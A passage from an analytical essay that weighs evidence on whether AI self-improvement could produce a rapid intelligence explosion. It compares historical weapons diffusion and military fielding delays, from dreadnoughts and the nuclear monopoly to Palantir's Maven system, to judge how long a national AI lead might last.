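With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double research effort. An explosion would then be possible only if each improvement made the next percentage gain easier to find. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. With an elasticity above 1, an explosion depends on whether extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, as in the growth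 equation.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. Their first model treats computing as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58. Their second treats experiments close to the size of the best current models as the input and gives −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

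The same purchases can suggest either that computing can replace researchers or that it can't. Suppose wages and staff numbers stay the same, the price of computing halves, and a company buys four times as much. Its spending on computing doubles, so its budget has shifted towards the input that got cheaper, as happens when one input can replace another. But suppose the best models also grew tenfold over the same period, so that a full-sized experiment needs ten times as much computing. Each experiment then costs five times as much, and the company can run only 40% as many. It spent twice as much on experiments even though they became more expensive, which suggests that it could not use people instead.

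Both estimates have serious weaknesses. If the first model were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have made no difference, but it reversed the result. The second model has worse data, because Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Training computing therefore appears on both sides of the second model's equation, and the estimate has to come mostly from changes in staff numbers. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training computing changed over the years.

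The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already predict some results from very small ones. More efficient algorithms would not by themselves remove the limit in the second model, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

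In practice, companies also keep buying chips. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. If experiments limit the pace of research, AI could keep improving quickly, but a sudden leap within months would be much less likely because research could not far outpace the supply of chips.

### Data, difficult tasks and training time

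Data may have contributed more to past progress than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of the published model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs 3.7 times. The models were tiny by current standards, and the ten tests used to compare them were fairly easy, so the ratio may differ for the largest models.

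The effect on a self-improvement loop depends on why the newer data were better. If it was mainly because they contained more human writing, AI research cannot easily repeat the gain. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. But the newer data were also better filtered, and AI can do filtering. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering gives a one-time boost, while AI could keep helping to create data and practice problems for the later stages of training.

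Models already learn mathematics and coding by making many attempts and finding out which succeed, and much AI research suits this method too. A shortage of data might therefore limit progress to fields like these without stopping AI from improving AI.

A more immediate problem is that AI cannot do some tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on problems with a clear score, such as making a program faster, but solve few complex debugging problems. Agents working alone on an algorithm also tend to run out of easy improvements quickly. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced between January and August 2026, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

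AI may soon be able to exercise good research judgement. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions. Models released in 2025 did better than the people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This is only partial evidence, because choosing well at one point in a project is easier than choosing a project that will prove worthwhile in a year. According to theoretical work cited by Chan and colleagues, an intelligence explosion could in principle happen even if some tasks are hard to automate, provided AI takes over research on both software and hardware fast enough. Nobody yet has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they will slow the rest of the research.

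Long training runs limit how quickly one model can follow another. gw estimates that five or six months separated OpenAI's first model after the break in the loss trend from GPT-6.2 Astra, which would fit training runs of three to four months. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much training time holds progress back. Of the four limits, it is the least likely to prevent an acceleration altogether, because growth can be very fast even if the time between models is fixed.

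### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold combines the effects of many of these limits. They assume that research effort and software efficiency both triple each year, so a tripling of one goes with a tripling of the other. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must be enough to triple research effort again. In the paper's logarithmic units, that gives the threshold of 15 per cent per point.

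The estimate of current gains, 9 per cent per point, comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes them four times as productive, each point added about 9 per cent. To meet the threshold over the same period, AI would have had to make them more than nine times as productive.

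The true figure could easily be lower than 9 per cent. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Faster engineers also do not raise total research effort proportionally, because research needs computing as well as people. On the other hand, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

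The threshold is just as uncertain, because estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort only triples, the threshold is about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would already exceed it. If efficiency grows 1.5-fold, the threshold is about 42 per cent. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If this rise in agent use means that research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and efficiency growth has not sped up, the returns to research are lower than the calculation assumes and the threshold is higher.

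AI has probably not met the threshold yet, but these numbers are too rough to rule it out.

### Thorstad's case against a singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that better data would make much difference. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), he disputes the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks this would require very fast growth to continue for a long time, and that such growth is rare enough that defenders of the claim need strong evidence.

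Thorstad gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process with many parts also tends to move at the speed of the part that is hardest to improve, and chips and energy are subject to physical limits. Finally, intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources that go into it. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly steady gains in performance. Thorstad argues that the best-known philosophical defences of the singularity hypothesis, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, do not overcome these problems.

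The growth equation already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, and an AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one. Chip companies took decades to recruit and train their extra researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI research were fully automated, the AI workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years even at the current rate of efficiency gains. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

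Thorstad's point about resources and intelligence fits the Epoch index, on which each doubling of computing adds about the same number of points. But if each point makes research a fixed percentage more productive, a steady rise in points can still make research productivity grow faster and faster.

Physical limits must eventually end any intelligence explosion. But an acceleration far too brief to produce the singularity that Thorstad rejects could still give one country several years of progress in a single year.

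His argument about the slowest part of the process is harder to answer, because the replies to it are mostly theoretical and the evidence on experiments is mixed. Forecasters have also tended to consider a large acceleration possible but unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective computing, which combines chips and better software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave it 8 per cent. Both groups answered before most of the measurements described above.

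### How to recognise a fast take-off

A single speed-up in AI progress would not be enough to identify recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, yet hardly any AI research was automated then. The speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

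A one-time jump can also look like a lasting acceleration. Another LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), redrew a METR graph of Anthropic's models. The scores fitted well with a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. One unusually large model could explain the jump. Anthropic's use of Mythos in its own research might explain the faster progress afterwards, but so could a larger budget or a better training method.

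In a fast take-off, progress would keep accelerating, and growth in chips, staff and spending would not explain it. The clearest sign would be that each doubling of software efficiency took less time than the one before. In Chan and colleagues' example, the first four doublings take about 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, for a total of 12.5 months, compared with 18 at a steady pace. After two doublings the difference is only about one month, far too small to detect when estimates of yearly growth differ so widely. Someone relying on public data might need a year or more to be sure that progress was accelerating, and by then the fastest part could be under way.

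Companies could find out sooner whether the loop would sustain itself by running the randomised trials that Cunningham and colleagues call for, which would measure how much extra capability adds to research productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic could randomly assign the two models to research teams with equal computing budgets. On the paper's central figures, the loop would sustain itself if the teams with Opus 4.8 got at least 15 per cent more research done.

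## How long past weapons took to spread

If AI research began to accelerate itself in one country, other governments might have anywhere from a few years to a few decades to respond, judging by past weapons. In under three years, Germany had its own version of HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. China put a stealth aircraft into service 34 years after the United States did.

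The answer also depends on whether one counts invention, fielding or mastery. A country has invented a weapon when the first one works, fielded it when its forces have enough to use, and mastered it when they know how to fight with it. Different countries can reach these points first. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, but the German army showed in 1940 what tanks could do when commanders grouped them into divisions and gave them radios and air support. Germany defeated France in six weeks that year, although France had at least as many tanks.

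### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that a state can adopt a military innovation only if it can pay for the equipment and its armed forces can change how they recruit, train and operate. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Rich rivals soon get a weapon that is expensive but fits easily into existing forces, while poor ones don't. If forces have to reorganise around the weapon, even rich rivals may need decades, and the first state to do so keeps its advantage for longer.

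Aircraft carriers are hard to adopt because they require both money and organizational change. A navy has to buy the ship and its aircraft, teach pilots, deck crews and escorts to work together, and promote officers who made their careers in aviation rather than on battleships. The Soviet Union built many nuclear submarines but never had a carrier fleet comparable to the American one.

The organisational half of the theory is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of how easily an organisation can change. Without one, it is easier to explain why an army failed to adapt than to predict whether it will. Horowitz also applied the theory to suicide bombing, which costs very little, and used a terrorist group's age as a sign of how rigid it was. Critics writing for H-Diplo | ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, argued that the group's size would be a better guide.

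### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

Political scientists have often assumed that copying a weapon is easier than inventing it, since a latecomer can avoid the inventor's mistakes. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this was true around 1900 but is much less true now. In 1905, for example, Japan's navy relied mostly on British-made warships, and by 1913 it had two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s, Japan was a leader in high technology and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16 it was modelled on, and cost at least twice as much.

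Gilli and Gilli put this down to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and any of them may interfere with others. The American F-22 stealth fighter runs on 1.7 million lines of code. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's ability to hide from radar. Engineers learn to deal with such problems by trial and error, and much of what they learn never gets written down. Even the country that invented something can lose this knowledge. When the United States tried to make more of a material it had used in the 1980s in nuclear warheads, most of the experts had left, and the work took ten years and more than $90 million.

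China had unusually good access to American secrets. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters, and China also obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. Its J-20 stealth fighter still entered service 12 years after the F-22, with underpowered engines and, in Gilli and Gilli's judgement, worse stealth.

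Some of this is out of date, because China has since built hundreds of J-20s and fitted them with better Chinese engines. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) also objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which a state can buy what it cannot make. Governments would have less need for export controls if complexity alone kept weapons from spreading.

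The argument applies better to the weapons that AI might design than to AI itself. A submarine designed by AI would still have a vast number of parts that somebody has to fit together. A trained model, by contrast, holds much of its know-how in its weights, which a thief can copy. Gilli and Gilli also thought that AI could only complement human engineers' intuition, which was a reasonable view of the AI of 2019. A system able to do an engineer's work could do much of the trial and error itself, at least where it can test designs in simulation.

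### Six weapons compared

The table shows when the first state used, tested or fielded each weapon, when a rival first had one, and roughly when a rival could use it well. The last column involves the most judgement.

| Weapon | First state | First rival | Effective use by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | By 1916, at the Battle of Jutland |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | Mid-1950s, with bombers able to reach the United States |
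| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 (a more limited design in 1953) | Late 1950s |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 2020s, but untested in combat |
| Precision strike with long-range cruise missiles | United States, 1991 | Russia, 2015 | From 2022, in Ukraine, with mixed results |
| Missile-firing drones | United States, 2001 | Iran, about 2012 | From 2022, by Russia in Ukraine, mostly with cheaper types |

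Britain's *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906 and Germany's *Nassau* in October 1909, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. Germany could have been quicker, since its navy had known about the idea of an all-big-gun battleship since 1903. But its shipyards kept developing outdated designs until late 1905, partly because Admiral Tirpitz feared that costlier ships would lose him support at home. Once Germany committed, its steel, gun and chemical industries helped it catch up fast. At Jutland, about 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45 per cent of British ones.

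Germany matched the quality of the British ships but never their number. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had 17, according to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS*. The new design had still given Germany an opening, because Britain's large fleet of older battleships suddenly counted for much less, which shows that a leap in technology can reduce the leader's existing lead.

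The length of the gap for the hydrogen bomb depends on which events are compared. The device the United States tested in 1952 weighed more than 70 tonnes, and no aircraft could have carried it. In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb by dropping it from an aircraft, six months before the United States first did the same. The American armed forces, however, had held a few usable bombs since 1954. Soviet physicists had been working on the problem since the 1940s, so their research was well under way when they learned of the American success. Where gaps were short, the rival usually had the necessary industry, and often its own programme, before the leader's weapon appeared.

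The long gaps are harder to interpret. Stealth took 12 years to spread counting from the F-22, as Gilli and Gilli do, but 34 counting from the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service. A long gap may also reflect a rival's lack of money or need rather than a failed attempt. Russia had little money for new cruise missiles in the 1990s, and a state that isn't fighting distant wars has less use for armed drones.

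Drones also show how a forecast of slow diffusion can go wrong. In Gady's *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), an interview, Mauro Gilli said that fears of drone warfare now looked "surreal", because reliable drones were hard to develop, vulnerable to simple countermeasures and dependent on communications that most countries lacked. Within a few years Russia and Ukraine were using drones by the million. Most were cheap machines, many of them assembled from commercial parts, rather than copies of the large American models he had in mind. Both armies also learned quickly under wartime pressure. A state that cannot copy a rival's best weapon may find a simpler one that does enough of the same job.

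The shortest gap in the table is imperial Germany's, at just under three years. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, an intelligence explosion makes AI software about 500 times as efficient in 17 months. A rival that took as long as Germany to catch up would do so only after that entire gain, although the leader would also need time to turn better software into weapons.

### The American nuclear monopoly

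The American monopoly on atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949, is the closest historical parallel to a sudden lead in AI. The United States neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor dictated terms to it, though the idea occurred to people. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) opens with a note President Truman wrote to himself in June 1946, in which he recommended getting plenty of atomic bombs and wrote "drop one on Stalin".

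The United States had invented the atomic bomb and used it twice, but for most of its nuclear monopoly it had barely fielded the weapon. Declassified American figures give a stockpile of 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. None of the 50 bombs in the 1948 stockpile was ready for use. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 bombers had been modified to carry the bombs.

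In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It did not expect the attack to force a Soviet surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. The Americans also knew too little about the Soviet bomb programme to make a smaller attack on it.

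The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States modest leverage, far short of a decisive strategic advantage. It did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviet blockade of West Berlin that began in June. It may have made Stalin more careful, though. Bas and Coe point out that the Soviet Union avoided provoking the United States to the point of war before it got its own bomb in 1949 and became much bolder afterward, most clearly when it approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

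One common explanation for American restraint is that the losses in a war would have been too great, because the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and the Soviet army could have retaliated in Europe. Other scholars stress morality. Truman's officials doubted that the public would support an unprovoked attack that killed millions of civilians.

Bas and Coe think that neither explanation is sufficient. From 1950 the United States greatly strengthened its army and nuclear arsenal within two years, and it could have done so from 1946 if it had wanted to prepare for war. They suggest that it saw no need to hurry. American intelligence agencies thought that the first Soviet test would most likely come by 1953, with a low probability of one in 1951 or 1952, and some influential analysts expected it much later. In Bas and Coe's model, the incentive to attack in a given year is the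 chance that the rival will soon get the weapon, multiplied by the power that the leader would then lose, so a 5 per cent chance gives a tenth of the incentive that a 50 per cent chance would. An attack in 1947 would have meant fighting a full war to prevent something that seemed years away.

The Soviet test of August 1949 therefore came as a shock. Spies and good scientists had brought it forward, and secrecy had kept the Americans from noticing. Bas and Coe accept that the evidence fits the older explanations as well as their own. If they are even partly right, though, American leaders held back because they mistakenly thought they had more time.

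This makes the case a weak basis for predicting what a state with a large AI lead would do. Such a state might expect its lead to last only months, and so feel much more pressure to use it. It might also be able to disable a rival's weapons without killing anyone, an option Truman lacked, and this would not raise the same moral objection as bombing 70 cities. On the other hand, the main rivals of the United States can now retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do in the late 1940s.

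Bas and Coe also describe a case in which tribes used a temporary lead to attack. In the early 19th century, European ships began selling muskets to Maori tribes in northern New Zealand. These tribes attacked others that had none, killing, enslaving or driving out many of their neighbours. The Musket Wars lasted almost 30 years and by some estimates reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the armed tribes attacked partly because they knew traders would soon reach the others too. With muskets, the attackers faced little risk, and potatoes, another European import, fed them on long raids. The United States in 1946, by contrast, faced a far more expensive war and thought it could wait.

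### Will AI spread like electricity?

One secret project could produce an atomic bomb, and the bomb's effects were obvious as soon as it exploded. By contrast, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventions such as electricity and the computer change the balance of power when a whole economy learns to use them, which takes decades. In the late 19th century Germany led in important parts of the chemical industry, but the United States became the strongest economy. Ding attributes this to the United States being better at spreading machine tools and training large numbers of ordinary engineers. An essay by West Point's Modern War Institute uses Ding's work to argue that even a very powerful AI might not have the bomb's immediate impact.

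Ding's evidence is about economic strength over generations. It gives good reason to doubt that the first country to build a powerful model will automatically become the richest or have the best-equipped army, but it is less relevant to a single weapon. A government that wants to break into an enemy's networks needs one capable unit, and it matters little whether the country's farms and hospitals have adopted AI.

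Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make a similar argument about AI in general. They expect its effects to be as profound as those of electricity, and about as gradual. Somebody first has to turn a capability into a useful product, then people have to learn to use it, and then organisations and laws have to change. Each step can only happen so fast. In medicine and criminal justice, for example, many organisations still rely on decades-old statistical methods because simple models are easier to check for safety.

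In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say self-improvement would not change their view, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system and better technical design cannot remove them. They also warn against confusing access with use. OpenAI could give a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once, but almost a year after it released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Their original essay sets military AI aside, so applying their argument to weapons takes it further than they did.

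The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with almost all of this. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI transforming the world within a few years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement by both sides in Asterisk, traces the group's expectation of rapid change largely to the point when AI automates AI research.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful ones. A hospital may take years to approve a tool that predicts sepsis, but its doctors can open a chatbot today without asking anybody. The two sides also disagree about how much doctors already use chatbots. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a medical association's survey in which only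 about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier.

Software avoids some of the delays in the table. The owner of a model can replace every copy with a better version in a day, without building a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that deployment is now close to instant, but think this has sped up the whole process only slightly, because people and institutions still have to adapt.

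In Horowitz's terms, AI might also lower the organisational barriers to its own adoption, unlike earlier weapons such as battleships. People had to learn how to use earlier technologies, whereas an AI system can explain itself, train its users and take on work much as a new member of staff would. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. So far this is mostly a prediction, and the group accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require new robots or refitted factories.

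A sudden military jump would require only a few organisations to move fast. The AI Futures Project names AI laboratories, governments and armed forces as the adopters that matter most. The laboratories already use their own newest models, as the figures on automated research show. Armed forces can order people to use a system and can ignore some of the rules that slow down hospitals, but they also have rigid procedures and strong reasons to fear a weapon that fails. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $800 million in total with four AI companies, which shows interest in the technology but gives little indication of how soldiers will use it.

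In an interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre calls the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition", in which the winner will be the side whose military culture can absorb AI. He says AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. The fastest adoption will probably come in cyberwarfare, where AI can work directly on computer networks without waiting for ships, fuel or ammunition.

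## From better AI to weapons in the field

Most weapons, unlike cyberattacks, are physical objects that people have to build, test and learn to use. An AI system that produces brilliant designs would shorten only part of the process of fielding a weapon, and the rest could still take years.

To field a new anti-ship missile, for example, the armed forces first agree on a concept, such as one that flies 1,000 kilometres just above the waves. Engineers design it, build prototypes and test them, and factories then make it in quantity. Crews train on it, commanders work out a doctrine for using it, and technicians connect it to the radars, satellites and command networks that will find its targets.

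AI could probably help most with design. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, cites a weather model that runs about 45,000 times as fast as conventional simulations. Weather forecasting resembles the physics simulations that weapons designers rely on. Another AI project found nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, when researchers had previously found about 2,500 a year. The missile's engineers might use such tools to compare thousands of shapes, engines and coatings in a week. But they would still have to produce any compound predicted to be stable in quantity, and test whether a coating made from it could survive a flight.

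AI could replace some of the missile's test flights with simulations, if the simulations match the real missile closely enough. Companies with the best product development do this with a "digital twin", a virtual copy they keep up to date with data from the physical product. Few American weapon programmes have a digital twin that meets this standard, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's spending watchdog.

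Producing weapons requires materials, machine tools and suppliers, and one late component can delay every missile. AI could write the training manuals and run simulated battles, but crews would still need practice with the real weapon.

### How much time faster design saves

If AI speeds up one part of a programme, the new length is:

T' = T[(1−f) + f/s]

- T is the original length of the programme.
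- f is the share of that time that AI speeds up.
- s is how many times faster that share becomes.
- T' is the new length.

Suppose a programme takes ten years, three of them for design, so that f is 0.3. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the programme still takes 7.3 years. If design takes no time at all, the programme takes seven years, a further saving of less than four months.

The result changes a lot if AI also speeds up testing and production. The table is based on three years each for testing and production, and one year for training and integration.

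| What AI speeds up | Length of the programme |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years |
| Design, tenfold | 7.3 years |
| Design, tenfold; testing, twofold | 5.8 years |
| Design, tenfold; testing and production, twofold | 4.3 years |
| Design, testing and production, all tenfold | 1.9 years |

AI would have to make about 95 per cent of the programme ten times as fast for all of it to fit into the 17-month intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues describe.

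The formula assumes each stage starts only after the previous one ends. But a government in a hurry can build the factory while testing continues, at the risk of having to refit it if a test goes badly. Faster design could also make testing slower if engineers sent ten times as many prototypes to the same test range.

### What real programmes suggest

Major American weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO. With the shares assumed above, tenfold faster design would cut that to about 8.8 years. The average covers only the most expensive weapons, so it is a poor guide to how long cheap ones take. The average is also likely to rise, because several programmes have delayed important milestones without changing their delivery dates.

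Real programmes divide their time very differently from the example. The US Navy began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, as Generous and colleagues note. Instant design would not shorten those 11 years. Even modest changes to existing nuclear warheads typically take a decade.

Factories are not always the main obstacle. The US Army tried three times in eight years to develop a combat headset that shows soldiers digital information. It bought nearly 10,000 units, but GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) reports that the Army still had no operational capability. Better AI might have improved the design, but soldiers would still have needed to wear the headset in the field to find out whether it helped.

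Weapons programmes spend some of their development time finishing research. The Defense Department has a faster route for new weapons, which is meant to take no more than five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it had technologies that weren't ready, and GAO found that this delayed those 18. If AI could finish that research sooner, it would speed up more than the design stage.

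Governments could also shorten the fielding lag without better AI. Leading companies get a basic version to customers early and keep improving it, while the Defense Department usually sets all its requirements at the start. In November 2025 the department announced reforms to deliver weapons faster. Earlier reforms with the same aim achieved little, and the average delivery time has kept rising.

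### Undersea sensing and the life of a submarine

Weapons that take a long time to build also tend to stay in service for decades, so their designers have to guess what science will make possible decades later. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field would reach a level otherwise expected around 2130.

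The US Navy plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines, whose value depends on being hard to find. In this example, before the last submarine goes on its first patrol, undersea sensing has already reached the level once expected 50 years after the class retires.

The tenfold figure is an assumption. It matches the goal of Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. But Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. They point to work that uses AI to pick out a submarine's magnetic signal from background noise. AI also shows some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

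After a century's worth of scientific progress, the rival would still have to build better sensors, place them across large areas of ocean and connect them to forces that could act on what they detected. This would give the submarines' owner some time. However, if the advance were a better way of analysing signals from existing sonar, the rival could install it as a software update, while the owner might need more than a decade to build quieter boats. The owner might have other ways to protect its submarines.

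Generous and colleagues make a similar argument about defence planning in general. Such planning depends on weapons development keeping pace with science, and they expect AI to speed up science much more than weapons development. Jason Pruet co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent support.

### Updating the forces already in the field

A state can avoid much of the fielding lag by improving the forces it already has. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources on one screen and uses AI to help commanders find targets and plan operations.

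The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video for threats. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the system had more than 50,000 users and that, with the department's data platform, it had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. He also said that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Stanley was making the case for more investment, and his figures don't show how often the military chose the right targets.

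These gains took years. AI could soon spot objects in drone video, but that was little help to analysts who had to switch between eight unconnected screens and put their findings into PowerPoint slides. Engineers had to work alongside military units and build new tools around how the people there made decisions.

American forces fought a campaign with Maven before its formal approval was complete. By March 2026 every American regional command was using the software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month the deputy defence secretary ordered the department to make Maven a "program of record", which would give it stable funding. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that the order set a deadline of the end of the fiscal year.

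NATO's purchase of Maven shows how fast an alliance can adopt a system that already works. NATO completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, only six months after outlining what it needed, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by its communications agency, NCIA. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called this "insane by defence standards". Armed forces usually take years to buy, certify and deploy software, which by then is often out of date.

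NATO expected to start using Maven within 30 days of the announcement, but bringing it fully into service took much longer. Staff had to train on it, test it in exercises and get permission to run it on classified networks. It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Three months earlier, the deputy commander of a NATO headquarters that was about to receive Maven told Janes (2026) that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

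NATO took about 21 months to go from first outlining the requirement to full capability. This was extremely fast for a military alliance, and the product was already finished and needed no factory, but it still took four months longer than the intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues describe.

Later improvements could arrive much sooner. NATO's version of Maven can run models from different companies, so the alliance could install a better model without buying a new system. SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* quotes an officer on the project as saying that his team reached milestones within days or weeks instead of years. If a military already had such a system when an intelligence explosion began, it might start using each new model within weeks.

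It would also need enough computing power to run the new models. Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments measure how long they would take to redirect a country's computing to a national purpose in an emergency. That time would be part of the fielding lag for any military use of AI that needs large data centres.

People who are given a new model may not know how to use it well. The Pentagon's general AI service, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.2 million users, but Stanley reports that the department has trained only a little over 30,000 people, about one for every 40 users. Some of the others may have taught themselves. Commanders might also hesitate to trust a model that behaved very differently from the one they had practised with.

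### Better plans and cheap drones

Better planning could give existing forces a sudden advantage. Pruet and colleagues describe "traps", moves that look good at first but turn out badly several steps later. Suppose the harm from moving supplies to a certain port becomes clear only at the eighth step. A planner who looks seven steps ahead will fall into the trap, and one who looks nine steps ahead can set it. A small improvement in planning can therefore have a large effect when it lets a planner see far enough ahead to detect common traps.

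This argument works best in games like chess, where both players can see the whole board. In war, much of the relevant information is hidden. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that a general can choose between several lines of attack by privately tossing a coin. Even a superintelligent opponent could not predict the result, because it would have no way of getting the information it needed.

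Cheap drones are a faster way to turn new ideas into hardware, and many of Ukraine's cost less than $1,000. To avoid a 12-year programme, an AI system might suggest a drone made from parts already on sale instead of the advanced missile. The time saved would come from choosing a simpler weapon, which the formula does not cover because it assumes the weapon stays the same.

Armies still have to learn to fight with new weapons. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the NATO project's AI chief, told SIGNAL Media that the war in Ukraine resembles the First World War, when armies had not yet learned to combine tanks with aircraft. AI might work out good tactics faster, but units would have to practise them and their opponents would adapt.

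### Robot factories

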